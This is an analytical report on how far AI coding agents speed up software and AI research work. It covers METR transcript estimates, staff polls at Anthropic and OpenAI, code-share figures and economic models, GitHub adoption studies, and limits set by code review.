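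The resulting factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR regards them as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the seven people became, partly because they used Claude Code for work they would not otherwise have done. In an internal Anthropic survey that METR cites, staff estimated that such work made up 27% of what they did with Claude. In METR's own check, one staff member would not have made 3.5 of 8 pull requests without AI, and these accounted for about 47% of the time that person's work was estimated to take without AI. If those pull requests had no value, a factor of 5 would fall to about 2.7.

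The judge also tends to overestimate the unaided time. When a user closes a session without complaint, the judge usually counts the agent's work as a success. It reads each transcript separately, so it can miss that someone started a new session because the last one had failed. It also estimates how long an experienced generalist engineer would take, while METR's staff mostly work in their own specialities and would finish sooner.

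The transcripts leave out the rest of the working day, so the bound is softer for the day as a whole. In METR's example, a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude Code at a speedup of 4 and four hours in meetings has a speedup of only 2.5 for the whole day. METR calls the bound soft because AI could speed up someone's other work even more than their coding, although it thinks this unlikely for these seven people.

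At the end of a workday or the next morning, METR also asked several of the staff how many times faster Claude Code had made that day's work. All their answers were below the judge's estimate, and most were below its 90% confidence interval. People overestimated their speedup in the 2025 trial, so the judge's estimates, which are even higher than the staff's, need a large correction. However, the staff knew about the trial, which may have made them unusually cautious.

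#### Agents at work at the same time

The transcripts also yielded some of the few published figures on how many agents one person runs at once. METR averaged the number of active agents over the periods when at least one was running, first counting only the main agents the person started and then including the sub-agents those launched.

| Staff member | Main agents at once | Including sub-agents | Time savings factor | Hours with Claude Code per active day |
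|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 2.74 | 11.62 | 11.32 |
| B | 1.52 | 1.57 | 6.34 | 4.05 |
| C | 1.40 | 1.48 | 5.08 | 3.87 |
| D | 1.17 | 1.25 | 3.90 | 1.98 |
| E | 1.19 | 1.29 | 3.33 | 2.99 |
| F | 1.26 | 1.38 | 3.15 | 3.19 |
| G | 1.05 | 1.07 | 2.11 | 1.26 |

Six of the seven people mostly ran one agent at a time. Person A often had more than ten terminal sessions open, but averaged 2.3 main agents running at once. He wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the results, which sometimes let an agent run alone for one to three hours while he started others. In his most extreme session, he sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification. The judge estimated that this work would have taken 785 minutes unaided, which gives a time savings factor of 196.

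Taken literally, A's figures imply that he produced roughly 130 hours of an experienced engineer's work every day, as much as sixteen people working eight-hour days. More likely, agents did many things for him that nobody would have paid sixteen engineers to do. METR found that people had higher factors when they ran more agents, but it can't show that the extra agents caused this. Among D, E and F, though, those who ran more agents had lower factors. METR suspects that its trials missed part of the gain from agents because developers worked through their tasks one at a time.

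### Polls inside the laboratories

The highest estimates come from people who build the models. In spring 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff estimated a productivity gain of about four times from Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model. The estimate came from a Slack poll of 130 people.

Redwood Research objected that Anthropic had not explained what the question was, how long people had thought about it, or how much the company believed the answer. Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that researcher uplift at Anthropic was 1.55x. For research engineering alone, it guessed 1.75x. It also thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the question carefully would give estimates closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

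The two figures may estimate different things. METR guesses that people in Anthropic's surveys consider how long their current tasks would take without AI, a comparison that counts Cadillac tasks in full. Redwood Research's lower figure is itself an informed guess, so it can't be used to work out how far off the poll was.

By October the figure had tripled. The Indian Express (2026) reports that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The numbers come from informal Slack polls and interviews that METR used in its November 2026 report on Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives 12 times as the top of the range, not the average.

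According to Infobae, METR treated the poll answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because individual gains do not speed up the company by the same amount. METR had better material than a Slack poll, including surveys by team and about 15 interviews with key staff, but it still described the self-reports as "challenging to interpret", in a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

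Someone 12 times as productive would finish what used to be a year's work every month. METR estimated in the same report that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded without repeating the staff's figure. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

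### What people would give up to keep their agents

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using coding agents, instead of asking for a speedup multiple. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median respondent would give up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the most advanced agents for three months. When asked separately about headcount, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports 101 respondents.

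The answer about headcount converts roughly into an uplift. If a team of ten would accept shrinking to six to keep its agents, six people with agents must be worth at least as much as ten without them, so each person does about 1.7 times as much. Researcher uplift would be somewhat smaller, because extra people are worth less than extra speed. The total gain from AI is larger, though, if people who lost the newest agents could fall back on older ones. The answer about computing power is harder to convert, because the conversion depends on how well faster work can make up for missing experiments.

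By the same arithmetic, people who believed that agents made them 4 times as productive should be willing to give up 75% of their team, and those who believed 12 times should be willing to give up 92%. The two companies have different staff and tools, so this doesn't show that Anthropic's employees would refuse such a trade. There is still good reason to take the smaller figure more seriously, because people can name a multiple on Slack without consequence, while the question about headcount makes them picture particular colleagues leaving. However, nobody at OpenAI had to go through with the trade.

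METR's survey included a similar question, and the median participant said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month. METR considers this weak evidence. It had a model estimate the salaries, and some people offered more than their entire estimated pay. Employees also have little reason to pay for a benefit that goes mostly to their employer.

OpenAI also asked 28 researchers whether they would prefer its newest internal model or a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024, and all but one chose the newest model, according to Infobae (2026). This result sets no upper or lower limit on how much faster the researchers work, because they would make the same choice whether the new model were slightly more useful than the alternative or ten times more useful.

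### Anthropic's survey for its February risk report

Anthropic has also used its staff's opinions to judge whether a model is dangerous. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

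METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%, so Anthropic would have received the same result whether all 16 people thought the chance was 40% or zero. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

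METR also doubted that employees could judge the matter accurately, given how far developers had misjudged their own speed in its trial. It was especially sceptical that employees who had spent little time with a model could predict the most it might achieve with better software. METR rated this and the coarse answer options as significant problems.

METR had smaller objections to how Anthropic ran the survey. The survey's title named the safety level that the answers would help rule in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people initially gave an answer other than "Unlikely", and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant, but it did not contact the people whose answers implied a low risk. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but thought that employees might feel more pressure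 in a conversation than on a form.

Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of the model and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research.

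This survey's framing may have led employees to understate what the model could do, whereas participants in METR's trial overstated how much AI helped them. The direction of the error seems to depend on the question's purpose, which is another reason not to apply the same correction to every self-report.

### Better ways to ask

Self-reports are most useful when people don't have to imagine how their work would have gone without AI. Researchers know which tools they prefer and which tasks they no longer do by hand, but they are much less able to put a number on their speedup. If the same people answer the same question repeatedly, changes in their answers should be more reliable than any single figure, because the ratio between two answers is correct if both are off by the same factor. But the error may grow as people forget how long the work used to take, and informal Slack polls may not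 reach the same people each time.

METR wants to repeat its survey with the same participants to see whether their forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027 matches what they report then. It also recommends that laboratories ask about value instead of speed, and survey managers or people who study productivity, who may be less biased than those doing the work. Redwood Research would rather survey employees who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means, even if they are not a representative sample. Both proposals would probably reduce confusion about the question, but managers and forecasters can't observe how the work would have gone without AI any more directly than anyone else can.

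METR's most demanding suggestion, which would address that problem, is to ask people what they would accept for losing their AI tools for a month, and then take the tools away from some of them. People would have a reason to answer carefully, and those who lost access would find out how long their work takes without AI.

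## Code written by AI at the laboratories, and what it implies about research output

Laboratories also publish counts of their own code, which don't require anyone to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. People often confuse two of these figures. The share of code written by AI is the number of lines AI wrote divided by all the lines written in the same period. The amount of code per person is the number of lines a company produces in a period divided by the number of people who contributed. Only the amount per person can show whether people produce more code than they did before agents, because the share can rise from zero to 100% while everyone produces as much as before.

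### What Anthropic and Google have counted

By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the preview release of Claude Code in February 2025. The count covers lines merged into production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have given a higher estimate, 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers 80% conservative because its tracing misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically.

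The amount of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026. In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa puts it at 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another. Using 2024 alone or all four flat years gives the same result, but including 2025 would raise the baseline, which would make the growth since 2024 more than eightfold. Anthropic says the factor of 8 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

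Google reports AI-written code as a share of its code. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, reported 50% in June 2024. They divided the characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the total of accepted and typed characters, excluding pasted text. A few months later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a figure of just over 25% on an earnings call, according to ITPro's *Google CEO says more than 25% of the company's code is now*. The two figures probably count different things, since Google's engineers are unlikely to have halved their use of AI in those months.

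The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by* gives the later series as 25% in October 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next ‘26*, describes the 75% as new code that is "AI-generated and approved by engineers", but doesn't explain how Google counts it. For example, if an engineer rewrites half of a function before approving it, Google might count all of the function as AI-generated, or only half. Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reports that by October 2026 Pichai thought the percentage was no longer relevant, and Google was tracking productivity and quality instead.

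Some companies have set targets for AI use. Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025, according to internal documents described in TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Employees can meet a target like that by giving agents work they would have done just as quickly themselves.

### Why a high share is compatible with almost any speedup

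Suppose AI writes a share *s* of the code, and people still write a fraction *h* of what they used to write by hand. The total amount of code, compared with the amount before AI, is then

*M* = *h* / (1 − *s*)

If AI writes 90% of the code and people write as much by hand as they did before, the total amount of code is ten times what it was. If people write only a tenth as much by hand, the total hasn't changed. Even then, we can't tell whether the work got faster, because briefing the agent and checking its code may take more or less time than typing did.

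Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of very low-value code. A reader objected that engineers answer for the code they submit, so such a small gain would mean that code quality had dropped a lot. The reader expected productivity to rise at least fourfold. That argument holds only if the total amount of code has grown a lot. If AI writes 90 of the 100 lines that an engineer would otherwise have typed, quality can stay the same without a large gain in productivity.

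For Anthropic, with *M* at 8 and *s* at 0.8, the same formula gives an *h* of 1.6. The lines that Anthropic can't trace to Claude would then amount to 1.6 times everything each person used to merge, but engineers are unlikely to be typing more than they did before they had agents. Much of the remaining 20% is therefore probably Claude's untraced work or automatically generated code, and Claude's true share may be well above 80%.

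### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

To estimate what eight times as much code means for a researcher's whole job, Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and as compact as it was before 2025, that AI speeds up nothing except coding, and that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. He starts with the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard way for economists to describe output that needs two inputs:

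*Y* = *C*^β · *N*^(1 − β)

Here *Y* is research output, *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of everything else (thinking, writing, discussing results) and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If *N* stays the same and *C* grows by a factor *M*, research output grows by *M*^β. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI and now produce eight times as much code, researcher uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.83. The same rule applied to METR's engineer, where the value of her work was the square root of the product of her documents and pull requests.

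In this model researchers still spend half their time coding, so each hour of coding must produce eight times as much. By Amdahl's law, they would do their old mix of work only 1.78 times faster. Their new mix, which includes eight times as much code, would have taken 4.5 times as long without AI. The uplift of 2.83 falls between these two figures, which is the order METR expects when people divide their time well.

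The result depends heavily on β, the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, and Kwa's value of one-half is only a rough assumption. If the share was 30%, the uplift is 1.87, and if it was 70%, the uplift is 4.29. The uplift is 2 at exactly one-third, so Anthropic's code output implies a doubling only if coding took at least a third of researchers' time.

### Whether code can replace other work

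The Cobb-Douglas function also fixes how well code can replace other research work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In Cobb-Douglas, σ is 1. If an hour of coding starts to produce 1% more code, researchers raise the ratio of code to other work by about σ%. When σ is 0, extra code is useless without a matching increase in other work. Code can easily replace other work when σ is large.

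For any other value, Kwa uses a more general function with a constant elasticity. Uplift is then

*U* = [β·*g*^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

where *g* is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. Nobody outside Anthropic can observe *g*. But the amount of code depends both on *g* and on how much time researchers move into or out of coding, and the two effects together give

*M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ − 1)

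Once we know *M* and choose a σ, the two equations determine *g* and *U*. With σ = 2 and β = 0.5, the first equation becomes *U* = (*g* + 1)/2 and the second becomes *g*²/*U* = 8. Together they give *g*² = 4*g* + 4, so *g* is about 4.8 and *U* is about 2.9. In this case, researchers would spend 83% of their time coding.

| Elasticity σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
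|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding enormously faster for them to produce eight times as much code. That frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speedup per hour can explain the eightfold output.

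The cancellation is a coincidence of the number 8. Kwa shows that near σ = 1, the logarithm of the uplift changes by about

β(1 − β) · [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*]

for each unit of σ. The term in square brackets is zero when ln *M* is 2, which happens at *M* = *e*², or about 7.39. At *M* = 8 it is only 0.08. If Anthropic's code output rose to 20 times its old level, the same equations would give an uplift anywhere from 3.4 to 6.0 as σ goes from 0.5 to 2, and the method would be much less informative.

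The amount of code is more useful for estimating the uplift than a measured speedup per hour of coding would be. If we knew only that coding went eight times faster, the uplift would be 2.2 at σ = 0.5 and 4.5 at σ = 2. The amount of code narrows that range because it also reflects how researchers chose to spend their time.

Kwa also uses the table to rule out low values of σ. At σ = 0, no speedup in coding could more than double the amount of code, because researchers would have no use for more. At 0.3, Anthropic's researchers would be spending 3.5% of their time coding, which he finds implausible. He concludes that σ is at least 0.5. However, this inference depends on researchers writing only the code their research needs. If they write more, code output could rise eightfold even though code is a poor substitute for thinking, and the uplift would be lower than any figure in the table.

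### Routine code and code that matters more

AI probably speeds up work on low-stakes code, such as a script for a chart, more than work on high-stakes code, such as the software for a large training run. Kwa therefore treats the two separately. He assumes that they are poor substitutes for each other (an elasticity of 0.5) and that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. A 27-fold speedup on low-stakes code would therefore mean a 3-fold speedup on high-stakes code.

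Much of the eightfold increase then consists of low-stakes lines, which add less value. The uplift is 2.33 if low-stakes code took 90% of coding time before AI, and 2.66 if it took 30%. Kwa considers shares outside this range implausible. Below 30%, AI would have to speed up the writing of low-stakes code by a factor of more than 45 to account for all the lines.

According to the note, Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did, and this part seems to contain a small inconsistency. Its formula for the value of code implies that researchers divided their coding time badly before AI, unless the two kinds of code took equal time, whereas the rest of the note assumes they divide it well. Applying the main model's formula for *U* to both kinds of code gives a range of about 2.40 to 2.76. The uplift is above 2 with either formula.

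The cube root is an assumption too. The uplift would be lower if AI sped up trivial code more than 20 times and important code hardly at all. Kwa thinks this is unlikely, because people now write very little code by hand and many developers refused to work without AI in METR's second trial. The first reason is weak, since an agent can write nearly all the important code without making that work much faster. The refusals are better evidence of a real gain, but they don't show which kind of code it came from.

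### Longer code for the same function

If AI writes two lines where a person would write one, half of its lines are padding. In the Cobb-Douglas model with β at one-half, the uplift falls to 2 when the real increase in code is fourfold, so the estimated uplift depends heavily on the amount of padding.

Kwa used data from ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial who completed tasks both with and without AI. He estimates that they added 1.83 times as many lines on the tasks where AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57), though he calls this estimate "sketchy". Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, for which the model with two kinds of code gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

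This correction could be too large, because some of the developers' extra lines may have been tests or features rather than padding. It could also be too small, because the tools were different then and the developers read the code they merged. Researchers who no longer have time to read their agents' code may let it get even longer.

Kwa doubts that padding inflates Anthropic's figure by more than about a factor of two. Claude already wrote most of the company's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and by informal accounts its later models are not much wordier, so the rise from 2.5 to 8 must mostly have another cause. This is a good argument about the later growth, but it doesn't rule out padding in the initial rise to 2.5. If AI code was already 1.83 times as long as necessary by the end of 2025, real output was 1.4 times the old level at that point and 4.4 times by mid-2026, which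 is the figure he gets from the trial.

Lines of code may also be a poor measure of how much work was done, even within one person's output. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) found only a moderate correlation between the lines one person committed each day and its estimates of how long the work would have taken unaided. The quality of the code may have changed as well. Anthropic reports that many but not all of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

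### Code that nobody would have written by hand

Cadillac tasks, which people take on only because AI has made them quick, also add to the amount of code. METR staff, for example, have built a viewer for the dependencies between a project's tasks and redone a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check.

The models already allow for some low-value code, since each extra line adds less than the one before. A further discount is needed only if people produce more low-value code than the models predict. Kwa estimates a minimum value for this code, noting that AI speeds up most people at METR by less than 25 times on such tasks. An hour spent on one therefore produces code that would take less than 25 hours to write by hand. The same person could have spent that hour writing core code by hand, so if they choose sensibly, the low-value code is worth at least as much to them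 as an hour of core code. This makes it worth at least 4% of core code that would take equally long by hand.

If half of Anthropic's eightfold code output were worth a tenth as much as ordinary code, the useful output would be 4.4 times the old level and the Cobb-Douglas uplift would be 2.1. If three-quarters were worth that little, the uplift would fall to 1.6.

Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's API (the interface through which other software uses Claude) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic lists the fixes among work that would not have happened without Claude, so they were probably worth far less to the company than four years of an engineer's normal work. They also improved a product's reliability, which is not research. If the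 extra code comes mainly from people who don't do research, research output has grown by less than the models imply.

### Time spent coding for its own sake

These calculations assume that researchers write code only when it is the best use of their time. They may also code because working with an agent is fun or easy, and METR's early-2025 trial showed that people can keep choosing to use AI even when it slows them down. Kwa thinks Anthropic's staff are too experienced to make that particular mistake, but finds it plausible that they code more than they should, and expects the problem to grow as agents improve.

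In the Cobb-Douglas model, if researchers raised their coding time from 50% to 65% of the day only because they enjoyed it, their other work would fall to 70% of its previous level, and the uplift would be √(8 × 0.7), or 2.37. They would have to spend 75% of the day coding for the uplift to fall to 2. Anthropic could check for this distortion by publishing how its researchers divide their day.

### Who counts as a contributor

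Anthropic divides its code by the number of active contributors, meaning everyone who has written code in the past twelve months. If salespeople have started writing a little code with Claude, they lower the average, and the true increase among engineers is more than eightfold. If people who used to contribute occasionally have stopped, the average rises even though nobody is producing more. Kwa thinks this second effect is unlikely to be large.

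The uplift estimate also depends on how the code is spread among contributors. Anthropic writes that the "typical engineer" merges eight times as much code as before, but Kwa points out that 8 is a mean (total code divided by total contributors), not a median. Suppose everyone used to write the same amount and a tenth of the contributors now write half of the code. Those people produce 40 times as much as before, and the others 4.4 times as much. Averaging each person's uplift then gives 2.5 instead of 2.83, because the gains from extra code diminish for the heaviest users.

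### The disagreement within METR

Kwa concludes that agents' help with coding alone probably gives Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. The uplift could be higher because he counts only help with coding. If AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times faster, the Cobb-Douglas estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. None of these figures estimates Anthropic's pace of progress.

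The note says that others at METR disagree, and it includes the reasons of one of them, Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's developer trials. Rush agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible, but he objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from one number. He thinks that early in the automation of AI research "no single metric is going to tell us what's going on fully". He gives more weight than Kwa does to the objections about padding and low-value code, and is less willing to dismiss the question of who counts as a contributor. He estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times too long and about half of it is nearly worthless, Anthropic has closer to 2.5 times as much real code. The Cobb-Douglas uplift would then be about 1.6.

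Neither of Rush's figures is extreme. The 1.5 is well inside the interval from METR's trial, and nobody has published a measurement of how much new code is low in value. Any one of the objections, at a moderate size, leaves the uplift near or above 2. Two moderate objections together bring it clearly below 2, and so does one moderate objection combined with a coding share of 40% instead of 50%. The evidence for a gain well above 1 is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a doubling.

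Kwa thinks Anthropic's internal data could settle at least part of this, for instance by showing how long AI-written code is compared with human code that does the same job. METR examined internal evidence later in 2026, but Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative from the public version of METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

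## From code written to work finished: review as the limit

After code is written, someone usually has to review it before it is merged, and someone then has to package it into a release. The release is worth little if nobody uses it. If AI speeds up the writing and people do the later steps as before, the speedup in producing finished software should be smaller than the speedup in writing code.

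### How much of the gain reaches a release

Demirer and colleagues measured this for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers host and share code. They combined public records of each developer's work with Microsoft's internal data on Copilot use. In a matched event study, they aligned developers by the date they first used a tool and compared their work before and after.

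Each adopter is paired with a developer who never adopted the tool, had been about as active in the preceding weeks, and submitted a pull request on the same date one year earlier. People often try a new tool at the start of a busy spell, so requiring a pull request helps ensure that the match was busy too. The match comes from a year earlier because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

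The researchers express each developer's weekly output relative to their own average before adoption, then subtract the matched developer's change from the adopter's. If an adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 10 while the matched developer goes from 4 to 5, the effect is 150% − 25% = 125%. The table gives the average effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Agents that work alone |
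|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate |

Each row adds up to a total that Demirer and colleagues report in their abstract: about 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. But the 30% includes nothing from agents that work alone, because those agents can't publish a release. It is fairer to compare the 30% with the first two tools' effect on commits, about 145%, though most of the gain still disappears before release.

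Developers chose when to adopt each tool, so part of the effect could come from busy periods that would have happened anyway. To check, the researchers ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. Commits jumped when developers subscribed to GitHub Pro or started using Docker, which packages software, but the lasting effect was zero for GitHub Pro and 23% for Docker. Even if busy periods caused all of that 23%, most of the 109% effect for interactive agents would remain.

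The averages also count a rise from one commit a week to two the same as a rise from 100 to 200. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter, who are probably closer to full-time professionals.

The bottom row is the weakest part of the table. It covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption. Most had not, so the top and bottom rows partly describe different people. A release with twenty new features also counts the same as one with two. If developers now put more into each release, their finished output has grown by more than 30%.

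Use has not risen so far. About 100,000 new iPhone apps came out in April 2026, up from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before 2025's agents, and new Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level. But Demirer and colleagues could track early use in three stores, and in all three, the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps together collected in their first three months were flat or falling. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

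The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no more time for new apps than before. If time is the reason, the limit is demand, and faster review would not lift it. The study can't separate these two explanations, and it had barely a year of data on agents.

### Why the gain shrinks from stage to stage

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with new effort. Lines of code become a working file only after someone has fitted them together, and a pull request needs review before it becomes part of a project. If output at one stage grows by a factor *G*, and effort at the next stage stays the same, output there grows by

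*G*′ = [θ·*G*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1% more from the stage before. As in Kwa's model of research output, σ is the elasticity of substitution, in this case between one stage's output and the effort at the next. The values that best fit the autocomplete figures are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ is −3.

Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, a factor of 3.28. Putting that factor into the formula gives (0.25 + 0.75 × 3.28⁻³)^(−1/3) = 1.54, or 54% more files, compared with a measured gain of 51%. Putting each result back into the formula gives 30% more commits (36% measured), 19% more pull requests (11% measured), 13% more projects (14% measured) and 9% more releases (10% measured).

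With these values, even unlimited code would raise files by only 59% and releases by 9.5%, hardly more than autocomplete already achieves. This is a stricter form of the limit in Amdahl's law.

The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose two values to match five numbers. They call the model highly stylised, and unlike Kwa's model, it holds human effort at each stage constant. Some of GitHub's developers surely moved the time they saved to later stages, but the measured gains already include any benefit from that, and releases still rose far less than commits.

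Under the model, unlimited code alone would increase the number of files changed by at most 59%, but users of interactive agents changed 187% more. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help directly with later stages, by editing across files, summarising changes and preparing pull requests. The stage at which human effort limits output therefore moves later as the tools improve, from the step straight after writing code in 2022 to review for agents that submit their own pull requests.

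### A company that set out to double its output

Public GitHub data leave out most commercial software and show little of what happens inside a team. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

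The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to other developers in the same month. They estimate that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46 at the company's April 2026 level of use. Other methods gave smaller effects for adoption itself, and one could not rule out zero, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

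The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. The number of new features per developer roughly doubled, and the number of bug fixes rose by a factor of 2.6, though without records of each bug nobody can tell how many of those fixes repaired mistakes made by AI. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code started since 2022 and by 12% in older code, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. METR's early-2025 trial, which found a slowdown, also took place in large, old projects.

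He and his colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound on what a typical company could expect, because the one they studied was so favourable to AI, with unlimited tool budgets, many new projects and a public target. The bound applies to the tools of early 2026, and better agents could exceed it.

The study and Demirer and colleagues give different explanations for why gains grow over time. At the company, developers' output rose with the amount of AI-written code they had accumulated, which suggests that people learn to use the tools. Among Claude Code's first adopters on GitHub, the effect was steady for months and then jumped when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that better models matter more. He and colleagues tried to separate the effects of learning and better models but couldn't, because use rose steeply as the new models arrived.

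### What reviewers did with three times as many changes

The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%.

The share of pull requests with a written human comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without writing anything. Given the growth in volume, roughly four times as many changes went through without a written human comment.

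Changes that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, though they did not need more rounds of revision. Before the surge, nine-tenths of the pull requests that received written comments were finished within about 63 hours. That time rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Waiting times across all pull requests recovered, but only because more of them skipped careful review.

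Review therefore limited how many changes people could check, but the company still merged the rest. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes also fell slightly. Authors were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't show that the missing reviews were unnecessary. A high merge rate is weaker evidence of quality once reviewers approve changes without comment. Developers undo a change only when its fault is serious enough for someone to notice and trace. Faults that make code slower to change next year would not appear in the data.

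### Speed and quality across whole projects

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) found some of those slower-developing problems in open-source projects. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, they compared projects before and after their first pull request from a coding agent, using similar projects without agents as controls. They separately analyzed 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI use and 117 where developers had already used an AI code editor such as Cursor.

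In the first group, monthly commits rose by 36% and lines added by 77%. In the second, commits rose by 3% and lines added fell by 6%, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. The researchers suggest that the second group had already made the easy gains, and that its larger, more popular projects spent more effort sorting and reviewing contributions. The second group was also small, and its result for commits is compatible with anything from a fall of about 14% to a rise of about 23%, so it is weak evidence that agents add nothing to the gains from an AI editor.

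Code quality worsened in both groups. Warnings from software that scans code for likely faults rose by about 18%, although in the smaller group this could be chance. A score for how hard the code is to follow rose by 35% in the first group and 43% in the second. In the second group, the score was already unusually high two months before the first agent contribution, so agents can't have caused all of the difference. Most of these projects adopted agents in mid-2025, and newer models may write simpler code. If they don't, whoever changes the code later will have extra work, which will offset some of the time that agents save now.

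### Whether AI can take over the reviewing

Companies are already betting that AI can review code, so it matters how much AI reviewers miss. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested them on 1,800 review tasks built from human-confirmed bugs, each traced to the pull request that introduced it. The AI reviewers missed more than 20% of the bugs. They did worse on large pull requests that mixed several kinds of change, and better when they had more computing power. Earlier in the year, *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) reported that automated reviewers found only about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. The two tests count different things, so the difference between their results doesn't measure progress.

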